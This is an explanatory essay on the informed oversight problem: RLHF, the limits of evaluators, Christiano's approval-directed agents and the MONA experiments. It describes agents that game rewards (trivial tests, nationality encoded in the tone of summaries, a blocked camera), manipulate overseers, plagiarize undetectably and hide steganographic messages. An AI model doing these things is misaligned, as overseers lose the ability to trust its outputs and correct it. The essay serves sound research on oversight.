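# The informed oversight problem and what early feedback-based alignment proposals said about the limits of evaluators

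## How human feedback trains an AI system, and what an evaluator can get wrong

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many of its methods rely on feedback. A person judges how good a system's outputs are, and training makes the system produce more of what that person approved. These methods are only as reliable as the person's judgments. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano named one form of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to reward an agent correctly even though the agent may know things about its own output that the overseer does not. Over the next several years Christiano and others published proposals for training AI systems on feedback, which differ considerably in how they describe the evaluator's limits. Comparing them requires shared terms for the training procedure and for the ways an evaluator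 can misjudge outputs.

### The feedback loop

The agent is the AI system in training. The overseer, or evaluator, is the person or system that judges the agent's behavior, and these judgments are used to train the agent. In most work on language models (systems that write text), the overseer is a labeler, someone paid to compare or rate outputs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the training loop that later work adopted. While the agent acts and produces outputs, a person compares pairs of those outputs and picks the better one in each pair. At the same time, a separate neural network, the reward model, is trained to fit the comparisons collected so far. Its predictions serve as the agent's reward, the number the agent is trained to increase.

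Suppose a system that summarizes news articles writes two summaries of one article, and a labeler prefers the second. After training on thousands of such choices, a reward model can score a summary nobody has read by predicting how a labeler would judge it. In the next step, called reinforcement learning, the system writes many more summaries, the reward model scores them, and each round of training shifts the system toward whatever scored well.

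The reward model saves money by reducing how much feedback people must give. Christiano and colleagues judged that using a person's feedback directly as the reward would be too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes another advantage, which is that the arrangement separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The whole procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), it had become the central method for refining the leading language models by 2023.

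Some proposals drop the reward model from this loop and have the overseer score outputs directly. A developer can also skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the agent writes *n* candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Errors can come from the reward model, which may mispredict what the overseer would have said, or from the overseer, who may misjudge the output. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example of a faulty reward model from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it; the score according to the reward model rose while the actual game score plummeted. Fresh feedback can repair such a fault, because a person watching the new behavior sees that it is bad and marks it down. A misjudgment by the overseer is harder to repair because the training loop contains no other source of information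 about what is good.

### Four limits of an evaluator

In their survey of what can go wrong with RLHF, Casper and colleagues distinguish several reasons why people give poor feedback, four of which matter here.

One kind of evaluator mistake is random error. A teacher marking the ninetieth exam paper of the evening ticks a wrong answer that she would have caught in the morning, and the slip doesn't depend on what the pupil wrote. Labelers get tired and bored too, and those paid per item have a reason to hurry. But carelessness can also cause systematic errors. Casper and colleagues point out that labelers who look for text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive answers.

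An evaluator may also miss relevant facts because they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case mathematically and proves that under certain conditions RLHF must produce an agent that makes its performance look better than it was, goes out of its way to make an impression, or does both.

An evaluator can also see all the facts without understanding them. A patient reading her own blood results, for example, can see every number but not know which one should worry her. The British government's AI Security Institute gives the example of people who judge computer code but cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Extra time may not help much. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked model-written summaries with no time limit and missed over half of the critical errors.

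Finally, an evaluator may be open to manipulation, meaning that an agent's output can sway the evaluator without being any better. A reward model learns what people approve of, which differs from what is good, so anything that raises approval raises the reward. Examples include a confident tone in a wrong answer and agreement with the labeler's own opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. An agent can learn this behavior without intending to deceive, because confident wrong answers scored better than hesitant ones.

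Casper and colleagues class careless mistakes and missing facts as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them. They class lack of understanding and openness to manipulation as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method other than RLHF. They rightly call the line between the two soft, since a labeler with thirty seconds to read a long document has all the facts in front of her and still does not see them.

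### Why systematic error is worse than random error

For training, it matters most whether an evaluator's errors are random, with no connection to the output's content, or systematic, recurring on the same kind of output. Evaluators tend to make systematic errors when they lack facts or understanding, or when they are manipulated.

Suppose an agent can produce 1,000 candidate outputs. The overseer gives 980 ordinary ones a score of 0.5 and 10 excellent ones a score of 0.9. The remaining 10 get 0.95 because they have a flaw that the overseer cannot see and look slightly better than the excellent ones. An output chosen at random is flawed 1 percent of the time, but an output chosen for having the top score is always flawed. The overseer is equally competent in both cases, and an inspector who checked a random sample of the scores would find about 99 percent of them sound.

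The change from one result to the other is gradual. If the agent draws *n* outputs from a large supply with the same proportions and keeps the top-scored one, the chances are these:

| Candidates drawn | Flawed output wins | Excellent output wins | Ordinary output wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

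Some selection helps because it makes an excellent output more likely to win. That chance peaks at about 25 percent, near 69 candidates, and selecting from more candidates makes the result worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported a similar rise and fall in experiments where a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and a proxy model imitated the gold model. The errors were the proxy's rather than a person's, but selection works on both in the same way. The relation between proxy score and gold score also looked similar for best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, so picking the top-scoring output is a reasonable approximation of training.

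Suppose instead that an overseer has no blind spot but prefers a flawed output to a sound one in 10 percent of comparisons, at random. The majority of three independent labels is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, of five labels 0.9 percent, and of eleven labels 0.03 percent. The overseer with the blind spot gives the same wrong answer all eleven times. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) states more generally that, for one standard training algorithm, averaging over more attempts reduces the random part of the error but does not change a systematic bias in the reward.

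In practice, reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25 percent of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on a standard test, close to the result with clean labels. With half the labels corrupted it scored 0.757, and with entirely random labels it scored 0.532, about chance.

A short formula shows how much checking error training can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, which are programs or models that take the overseer's place and mark answers right or wrong. If a checker accepts bad answers at one fixed rate and rejects good ones at another, the useful part of the training signal is multiplied by J = 1 − (rate of false acceptance) − (rate of false rejection). With both rates at 10 percent, J is 0.8, so the signal is weaker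 but still points the right way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concluded that as long as J stays above zero, such noise mainly changes how long learning takes.

The overseer in the worked example accepts about 1 percent of the outputs that deserve rejection, so J starts near 0.99. By that measure, the overseer is a much better judge than the one who errs at random, but it always approves the flawed outputs that training leads the agent to produce. The formula fails because it treats the error rates as fixed. When errors are systematic, the false acceptance rate rises as the agent learns to produce more of the outputs that the overseer misjudges.

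In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final result much the same. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word in front. According to figures given by Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the model began writing what looked like computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct. Within about 50 training steps it was accepting almost everything, and learning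 stalled.

These experiments also limit the claim. When the checker wrongly rejected good answers in a certain format, the model dropped the format and recovered, so the dangerous systematic errors are false approvals that the agent can learn to trigger. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that an error shifting all ratings the same way did almost no harm. Random error can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and another in which one model lost about 4 points when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were flipped, while a second model collapsed at 30 percent. Adding data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that when data is the bottleneck, the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the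 number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases that improvement by roughly 41 percent. This law holds even with random noise in the labels, but the labels came from a model whose preferences counted as correct by definition, so the study could not detect a blind spot in the judge. Most of the evidence on training under error comes from mathematics problems and automatic checkers, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained anything used one family of models (Qwen), so the evidence supports the mechanism better than it supports any particular number for human labelers.

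The reliability of human overseers depends on which outputs they judge. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers people who answer all but a small fraction of ordinary questions correctly. Training may concentrate the questions they see in that small fraction, in which case their accuracy on ordinary questions does not guarantee that they will judge correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same problem when AI systems do research for human reviewers, because optimizing for approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Hiring more reviewers helps only if they err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. A high rate of agreement among evaluators is therefore weak evidence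 that their verdict is right.

### How a paper can state the caveat

Here, "the caveat" means an author's statement that a method works only where the evaluator can judge the outputs. It takes several forms, and a single paper may use more than one.

Leike and colleagues list as a numbered assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. They acknowledge on the same page that this can fail, for instance on yes-or-no questions. Because they state the assumption explicitly, others can test it.

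A scope limit names the tasks for which an author does not recommend the method. Leike and colleagues, for example, write that some tasks are too technical, too complex or too slow to show their effects for reward modeling "by unaided humans". A scope limit is weak because nothing happens when someone ignores it.

When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model to people's choices, they included a noise term for evaluator mistakes, assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect judge, but it doesn't account for a judge who is wrong in the same way every time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that work on noisy labels often assumes labels are flipped at random because researchers still don't understand well how the mistakes arise.

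An author can also name the difficulty and leave it for later work, as Leike and colleagues do. They propose that AI assistants help people evaluate the next, more capable agent, and say that whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next is an important open question. A reader can then check whether anyone took up that question.

A paper can also report how often labelers preferred a model's outputs without discussing whether they could tell good outputs from bad ones. This omission matters more for some tasks, such as judging computer code, than for others, such as comparing two-second clips of a simulated robot.

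## Approval-directed agents and what the overseer must know

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* appeared in December 2014, sixteen months before he named the informed oversight problem. It proposed building AI systems that choose each action by predicting what a person would think of it, as an alternative to systems that pursue goals. Earlier writing on AI safety had mostly assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals acceptable to people.

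The essay calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely rates anything because Arthur predicts the ratings, so Hugh can oversee many agents.

A goal-directed agent ranks outcomes and picks the action it expects to lead to the best one. If its goal is to raise money for a charity and fraud would raise the most, it commits fraud unless its designers included honesty in the goal. Arthur, an approval-directed agent, avoids fraud because he expects Hugh, his overseer, to rate it badly.

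### Why approval might be safer than goals

Designers who give an agent the wrong goal may be unable to correct it later, since an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to keep it. Christiano calls this lock-in. An approval-directed agent like Arthur locks in few design decisions. If Hugh would approve of a change to Arthur's reasoning, or even of a different overseer, Arthur makes the change. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a November 2015 essay, Christiano considers an agent that has been told to switch off but believes it would serve its users better by staying on. The agent switches off if the user would rate that higher than staying on.

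Christiano also expected mistakes in the setup to cause mild failures. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions after a superficial look, *Approval directed agents* predicts that Arthur "would just behave lackadaisically" and that Hugh would quickly notice. This seems too optimistic for an agent that searches hard, because it would tend to find actions whose flaws a superficial look misses.

The overseer can also start with modest abilities, because it only has to judge a modest agent's next action. Judging outcomes for a very capable agent would, in principle, mean evaluating the entire future of the universe. As Arthur improves, he can advise Hugh or oversee a more powerful successor. This plan works only if each overseer can recognize a better one. Christiano later developed the idea into iterated amplification.

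### The weaker of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good his decisions can be. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur makes moves that Hugh would think are good, even when an optimal player would move differently. He will not give up his queen to win the game if Hugh cannot see why the sacrifice works.

Christiano suggested several ways to raise this limit. The Hugh in Arthur's predictions can think for much longer than would be practical for the real Hugh, and he can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second and the hypothetical Hugh can think hard about each, the resulting system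 could be much smarter than Hugh.

Christiano listed three big concerns for follow-up research, and one was whether this is enough. He asked whether approval-directed agents are generally as useful as goal-directed ones, or whether they need an extremely powerful overseer, and he was "cautiously optimistic". The other two concerns were whether designers can define approval by examples, and whether an intelligent agent can do without goals internally. On this list, Hugh's limits threaten Arthur's usefulness more than anyone's safety. A separate heading, "Ignorance", covers Arthur's ignorance of what Hugh approves of, not Hugh's ignorance about the action. Christiano doubted that Arthur's ignorance was a serious problem.

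### How a rating rule can mislead

Even an overseer who knows everything relevant can steer Arthur wrong. In *Approval directed agents*, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action a rating of 0. Arthur's expected ratings are then:

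| Action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stay put | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Arthur drives. Hugh's rule rewards the action most likely to be right and takes no account of how bad it is to be wrong.

Christiano suggests two changes and thinks Hugh should probably make both. Hugh can judge the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it, and rate the crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Hugh can also make the ratings reflect the stakes by giving a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for needless caution. If a safe crossing is rated 1, a collapse 0, and staying put 0.995 whether or not the bridge would have held, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays put. Christiano adds that both changes are easier if Hugh understands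 what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

### What Hugh has to know

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes that to evaluate an AI system's action well enough to guide its behavior, an overseer must know everything the system knows, but doesn't need to know more. He imagines a system choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, using at least as much evidence and thinking time as the system has. The system can then do as well by predicting the overseer's opinion as by predicting where the diamond is.

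The argument depends on the condition about evidence. If the system has noticed a scratch that points to box B, but the overseer has missed it and favors box A, the system earns a higher rating by choosing A. For Christiano, a key question is whether people can use AI assistants to understand everything their AI systems understand. He expected real overseers to have about a week with such assistants, and called it a big open question whether that would inform them well enough.

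In the easiest version of the 2014 proposal, *Approval directed agents*, a system that can answer questions in ordinary language has to predict how Hugh would rate an action if he "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to decide. The real Hugh doesn't need this understanding because the hypothetical assumes it. In a harder version, Arthur learns from examples of ratings that the real Hugh has entered, so Hugh's actual understanding matters. Christiano was less comfortable with that version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. He later added a note saying that researchers could aim at systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network, and that these most resemble learning from examples.

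### Approving how Arthur thinks

In the 2014 essay, Christiano acknowledges that Hugh may rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find such actions and take them. He raises this while discussing another worry, that Arthur might use goal-directed reasoning internally to predict Hugh. His answer to both is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur then performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly, whether or not it helps secure a high rating at the end. Hugh would presumably disapprove of searching for actions that he misjudges, so Arthur would not do it.

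One reader objected that this only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings down a level. The objection is good because Hugh now has to understand Arthur's reasoning as well as his actions, and a harmful line of thought may consist of steps that each look harmless. Approval also can't guide the lowest-level steps. A program moves data between registers because that is the next instruction, and Christiano accepts that asking for approval of every such move would lead to an infinite regress.

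Standard training methods pose a further difficulty. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later, undated essay by Christiano, notes that gradient ascent and trial and error adjust a system's internal weights by working backward from the desired output, and nobody approves the intermediate steps. Christiano asks whether user feedback could adjust internal processes directly but leaves the question open.

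### A protocol for occasional review

That later essay also turns the 2014 idea into a procedure that Christiano said people could code immediately. The procedure uses two learning systems, A and B, and a human operator.

1. A proposes an action. In 99 percent of cases it goes ahead without review.
2. In the other 1 percent, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B stays silent, the action goes ahead and B scores 0.
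3. If B challenges, the operator examines both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can start additional approval-directed agents to identify and weigh possible faults. These agents never skip review in step 1, so every action they propose is open to challenge.
5. The operator scores A at +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B at +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate. (Christiano's summary of the scheme allows any score from −1 to 1.)
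6. Nobody carries out the challenged action, and A makes a new proposal.

The two systems learn only from cases that receive a score, so they choose as though each case will be scored. If B expects the operator to uphold a challenge with probability *p*, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 for challenging and 0 for staying silent, so B should challenge whenever *p* is above one half. B therefore gains nothing by raising a real fault that the operator would fail to recognize.

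Christiano says the protocol rests on three hopes. The first, which he calls explicability, is that AI systems will be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. The explanations must be rigorous enough for someone to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. He calls this "a tall order", since training a system to fly a drone well, for example, seems much easier than training it to explain to an operator why a particular motor command suits a particular moment.

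Efficacy means that the operator, with help from other approval-directed agents, can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. She has to do this without any outside source of correct answers. Soundness means that A cannot learn to undermine the evaluation, for instance by finding useless actions that withstand criticism. The operator can find weaknesses by running the procedure and correcting whatever goes wrong, but this works only for problems mild enough that a few failures are acceptable.

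The first two hopes are trivial when the operator can let the system do the task and look at the result. They matter when she can't tell whether the system has succeeded, when the task takes very long, or when a demonstration would give the system a chance to interfere with her evaluation. Christiano had earlier recommended passing the output of A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter, but he removed this safeguard before publishing this version because he concluded that A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter. He wrote that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

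### Actions that manipulate the overseer

A reader of the 2014 essay illustrated the objection about manipulation with a thought experiment. Suppose a computer holds a perfect simulation of Hugh, shows a copy of him a description of every possible course of action, and takes the one he approves of most. This search would find a description that brainwashes Hugh into approving.

Christiano replied that the search would find a brainwashing *sequence* only if Hugh rated whole sequences. If Hugh rates individual actions, the search finds actions that lead him to approve. Christiano added that the harm would come from describing the action to Hugh, not from carrying it out. He said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process generating the actions, but conceded that even with a dumb generator, a long enough search will find actions on which Hugh performs poorly.

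The reply reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a real operator does look at descriptions. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts that once people train systems on actual ratings, the systems' actions "will be optimized so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. *Concrete approval-directed agents* distinguishes between recoverable attacks, such as a deception that B rebuts, and unrecoverable ones, such as a threat or hacking the operator's computer to register approval before B can respond. The operator's main protection is being able to consult many slightly weaker AI systems. Christiano was unsure how well this would work against systems much more intelligent than their users.

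### Training on foresighted approval

A decade after the first essay, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a related idea into a training method in *MONA* and tested it at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designers would not want. They were particularly concerned about multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

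Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it trains an agent to increase the sum of its present and future rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", never counts rewards from later steps toward earlier ones. Instead, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer beforehand.

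Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings, using the same feedback for both. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

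In the second setting, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the agent hid nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score rose above what was possible without that information and fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. The monitor mattered little to these results. When the researchers accidentally made it reward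 mentions of nationality, the ordinary agent still concealed nationality, probably because the underlying model already tended not to mention it.

In the third setting, an agent pushed blocks across a grid into a hole watched by a camera. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block, as intended. Adding noise to the approval score made good behavior less consistent, but even with large noise, some planning horizons still gave strong performance without hacking.

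Whether the agent hacked depended on how designers built the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by the loan decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The hacking returned, because the agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the results of carrying it out. That counts against one of the resources Christiano gave Hugh in 2014, the benefit of hindsight, at least when hindsight means scoring the agent's actions by their results.

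MONA has the same ceiling as the 2014 proposal. Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The researchers developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and they do not recommend it for current ones. For those future systems, losing some brilliant moves may be worth the protection against harmful ones.

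MONA also does not improve the overseer's judgment of a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns memorized answers, and MONA does nothing to prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards but still has one to influence its current approval, for example by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. They advise designers to choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Their experiments used language models and programmed scores in place of a human overseer, so they could not test how well people evaluate such steps. An agent could also explain to the overseer why its action is a good idea, as Christiano's protocol requires, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

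## The informed oversight problem stated

Christiano held that a good overseer must know everything the agent knows about an action. An obvious way to meet this condition is to choose an overseer more capable than the agent. Christiano examined this idea in two essays in early 2016. *Adequate oversight* describes conditions under which it works. *The informed oversight problem* shows how it can fail even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, has more information and wants the right thing.

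### The setup

The problem concerns one agent, A, and one overseer, B. (B rates A's work here, unlike the B in Christiano's review protocol, which challenged it.)

1. A receives an input *x*, such as a request for an essay, and produces an output *y*.
2. B examines *x* and *y* and returns a number, B(*x*, *y*).
3. A receives this number as its reward, and training searches for a version of A that earns high rewards.

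The output also has a true value, U(*x*, *y*), which is how good it is by B's own standards. B cannot look this value up, so B(*x*, *y*) is an estimate of it.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders's response to Christiano's essay, describes the goal as an agent that maximizes U "to the best of A's ability". An agent meets this modest standard if it writes a mediocre essay because it can't write a better one, but not if it could write a better essay and submits a worse one because B will rate it higher.

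Christiano assumes that B is aligned, so its ratings are honest attempts to estimate U. He also assumes that B is better informed than A and stronger, meaning that it can do more thinking. These generous assumptions remove most of the ordinary reasons for bad feedback, such as boredom, haste and ignorance of the subject. Any difficulty that remains will also affect real labelers, who have fewer advantages.

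Surprisingly, a difficulty remains even with such an overseer. A mathematics professor can mark a first-year student's exam reliably because she can solve every problem on it herself. The student can't raise his mark by guessing what she will like, because she likes correct answers and recognizes them better than he does.

### When a better-informed overseer is enough

*Adequate oversight*, from February 2016, describes an idealized case in which this intuition holds. A and B are both perfect Bayesians, meaning they assign probabilities to everything, update them correctly on new evidence, and immediately see every conclusion that follows from what they know. B's evidence is also strictly finer than A's, so B can tell apart any two situations that A can, and some that A can't.

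B rates an output at its expected value given B's evidence. A doesn't have all of that evidence, so it has to predict the rating by averaging over what B might know. If A and B started from the same prior probabilities, a standard rule of probability gives the result:

E[ E[U(*y*) | B's evidence] | A's evidence ] = E[U(*y*) | A's evidence]

The left side is the rating A expects for output *y*, and the right side is A's own estimate of *y*'s value. The two are equal for every output, so the output with the highest expected rating is also the one with the highest value by A's estimate.

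Suppose a roof leaks and A has to recommend repairing either the chimney or the gutter. B will rate the recommendation by the probability that it stops the leak. From a stain on the ceiling, A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the chimney is at fault. B has seen the stain and also has a moisture reading that A hasn't seen. A high reading would raise B's probability for the chimney to 95 percent, and a low one would reduce it to 20 percent. A thinks there is a two in three chance that the reading is high. The rating A expects for the chimney repair is therefore 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.70, the same as its own estimate. For the gutter it expects 0.30. A recommends repairing the chimney, as it would if it cared only about stopping the leak.

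Maximizing B's expected rating is still close to A's best effort if B's ratings are slightly off. Suppose the rating A expects for each output is within 0.02 of what A thinks that output is worth. At worst, A chooses an output that B overrates by 0.02 over one that B underrates by 0.02, and loses 0.04 by its own estimate.

This can work even when B is wrong. In the roof example, the moisture reading may mislead B, but A can't tell in advance which way, so it can't take advantage of the mistake. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, requires B's rating to be an "efficient" estimate relative to A, roughly one whose errors A cannot predict. Christiano proposed a similar standard, under which the agent should be unable to predict which of two outputs with the same expected reward people would prefer.

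### How a weaker agent can know more about its own output

Real reasoners, human or artificial, have limited time, so they don't see every conclusion that follows from what they know. B can miss a fact about an output even when that fact follows from B's evidence, and A may already know it because of how A made the output.

That breaks the Bayesian argument, which holds only if B's evidence includes everything A has. Even if B has A's data, a larger library and ten times the computing power, it lacks the reasoning A used to choose *y*, which concerns the very output B has to rate. B may have the better estimate for most outputs, but A searches among outputs rather than submitting them at random, and it may come across one for which it has found an argument that B will not find. If that argument shows the output is worthless but B would rate it highly, A is rewarded for submitting it.

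Arbital illustrates the gap with a Sudoku puzzle that has many possible solutions. A must fill in some of the squares in a way that is consistent with a solution to the whole puzzle. A solves the puzzle and submits part of its solution, so it knows that its answer is good. B sees only the submitted squares. B can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether A's answer can be completed. The example needs a much larger grid than a newspaper Sudoku, for which a computer can settle the question quickly.

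Christiano's main example is plagiarism. In Saunders's account, A has to write an original critical analysis, using the books in a library as sources. The library is so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it when deciding A's reward. A can copy an analysis from one book, but B would have to check every book to be sure that A didn't.

Suppose the library has a million books and B can check 1,000 of them at random. B would rate A's honest work at 0.6. A copied analysis is better written and gets 0.95, or 0 if B finds the source. Copying therefore has an expected reward of 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949, compared with 0.6 for honest work. B would need to check about 368,000 books for each analysis to bring the expected reward for copying down to 0.6, while A needs to open only one. B's greater intelligence helps it judge the argument and the prose, but the copied analysis does well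 on both.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the problem in which a system writes novels. Even a system much less intelligent than the person judging it could plagiarize a novel using a simple rewriting scheme that a text search would miss. Someone comparing the two novels side by side would easily see the copying, but the judge would have difficulty knowing which novel to compare with the new one.

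Taylor and colleagues separate this problem from scalable oversight, which in 2016 mainly meant getting good supervision when human feedback is limited. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, and it can be hard even when feedback is plentiful. The two problems overlap in the plagiarism example, since B could catch every copy if it had no limit on how much it could read. But Christiano showed with a toy model that even a budget that is generous by ordinary standards may be far too small.

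### The oracle model

In the model, A and B can both query an oracle, O, which takes any string of bits and returns another string. The same query always gets the same answer, but the answers follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to ask. Reasoners can make a limited number of queries but do unlimited other computation, so a stronger reasoner is one that can make more queries.

A's input *x* is a string of, say, 20 bits. A has to find a string *y* that passes a test B can easily run. An honest search finds a passing string about once in 2²⁰ (roughly a million) queries.

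A can also take a shortcut by making up a 160-bit string *z*, writing *x* after it twice, and asking the oracle about the result, *zxx*. The answer, O(*zxx*), passes B's test, but the model's rules make any string obtained this way worthless, so its true value U is 0. This rule represents the ban on copying, and *z* represents the book that A copied from.

| | Honest search | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
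| Queries A makes | about 1,000,000 | 1 |
| B's test | passes | passes |
| True value | high | 0 |

B needs to know *z* to expose the shortcut. With *z*, B could confirm in a single query that O(*zxx*) matches A's output. Without *z*, B has to try the possible values one at a time, and there are 2¹⁶⁰ of them, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Even if B could make about a trillion queries, a million times as many as the honest search needs, its chance of finding *z* would be less than one in 10³⁶.

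Marking more strictly doesn't help either. B can't distinguish the two kinds of passing string, so it has to give both the same score, *s*, while strings that fail get 0. The shortcut earns *s* every time. An honest search limited to 2²⁰ queries succeeds about 63 percent of the time, so it earns 0.63*s* on average, and A does better by cheating whenever *s* is above zero. B may realize that A is cheating and lower *s* to zero. Its ratings of A's work are then accurate, but honest work also earns nothing. An overseer can therefore estimate the value of an agent's work correctly and still give the agent no reason to do it well.

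The model is an extreme case, because its oracle's answers have no pattern and few flaws in an essay or a business plan are as well hidden as a random 160-bit string. It is still a counterexample to the general claim that a stronger overseer can always reward a weaker agent correctly from the output alone. It does not establish how often real tasks offer a similar shortcut, which is an empirical question.

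Taylor and colleagues give another, more concrete example, which they admit is less plausible than plagiarism. A system draws pictures of cats, and an overseer has to make sure that it isn't hiding messages to a third party in the least significant bits of the image, a technique called steganography. Those bits should look random, and so does an encrypted message. If the overseer lacks the decryption key, greater intelligence won't help her tell a clean picture from one that contains a message.

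These cases are harder than the Sudoku. A comment on the Arbital entry points out that an agent with a good Sudoku answer can justify it by showing the full solution, and designers can easily give it a reason to do so. With a cat picture, the agent can prove that the picture contains a message, but it can't easily prove that the picture contains none. Similarly, in the oracle model, an honest A cannot show that no *z* would have produced its string. The useful information is evidence against the output, and the agent earns a higher reward by withholding it.

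### Why Christiano thought the problem mattered

Christiano thought that any method that trains agents with rewards might need a solution to the informed oversight problem. A person or program has to determine the reward, and if the agent knows more about its output than this evaluator does, a high reward no longer guarantees good work. He also argued that two common alternatives to directly rating outputs have the same problem.

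One alternative is imitation learning, in which the agent learns to produce work resembling the overseer's own. A common version trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's work from the overseer's, and rewards the agent for fooling it. Suppose the overseer would draw an original picture and the agent copies an existing one with some changes. The discriminator has as much trouble recognizing the copy as B has recognizing plagiarism. It can't be shown how the agent made the picture, because it isn't supposed to know whose work it is looking at.

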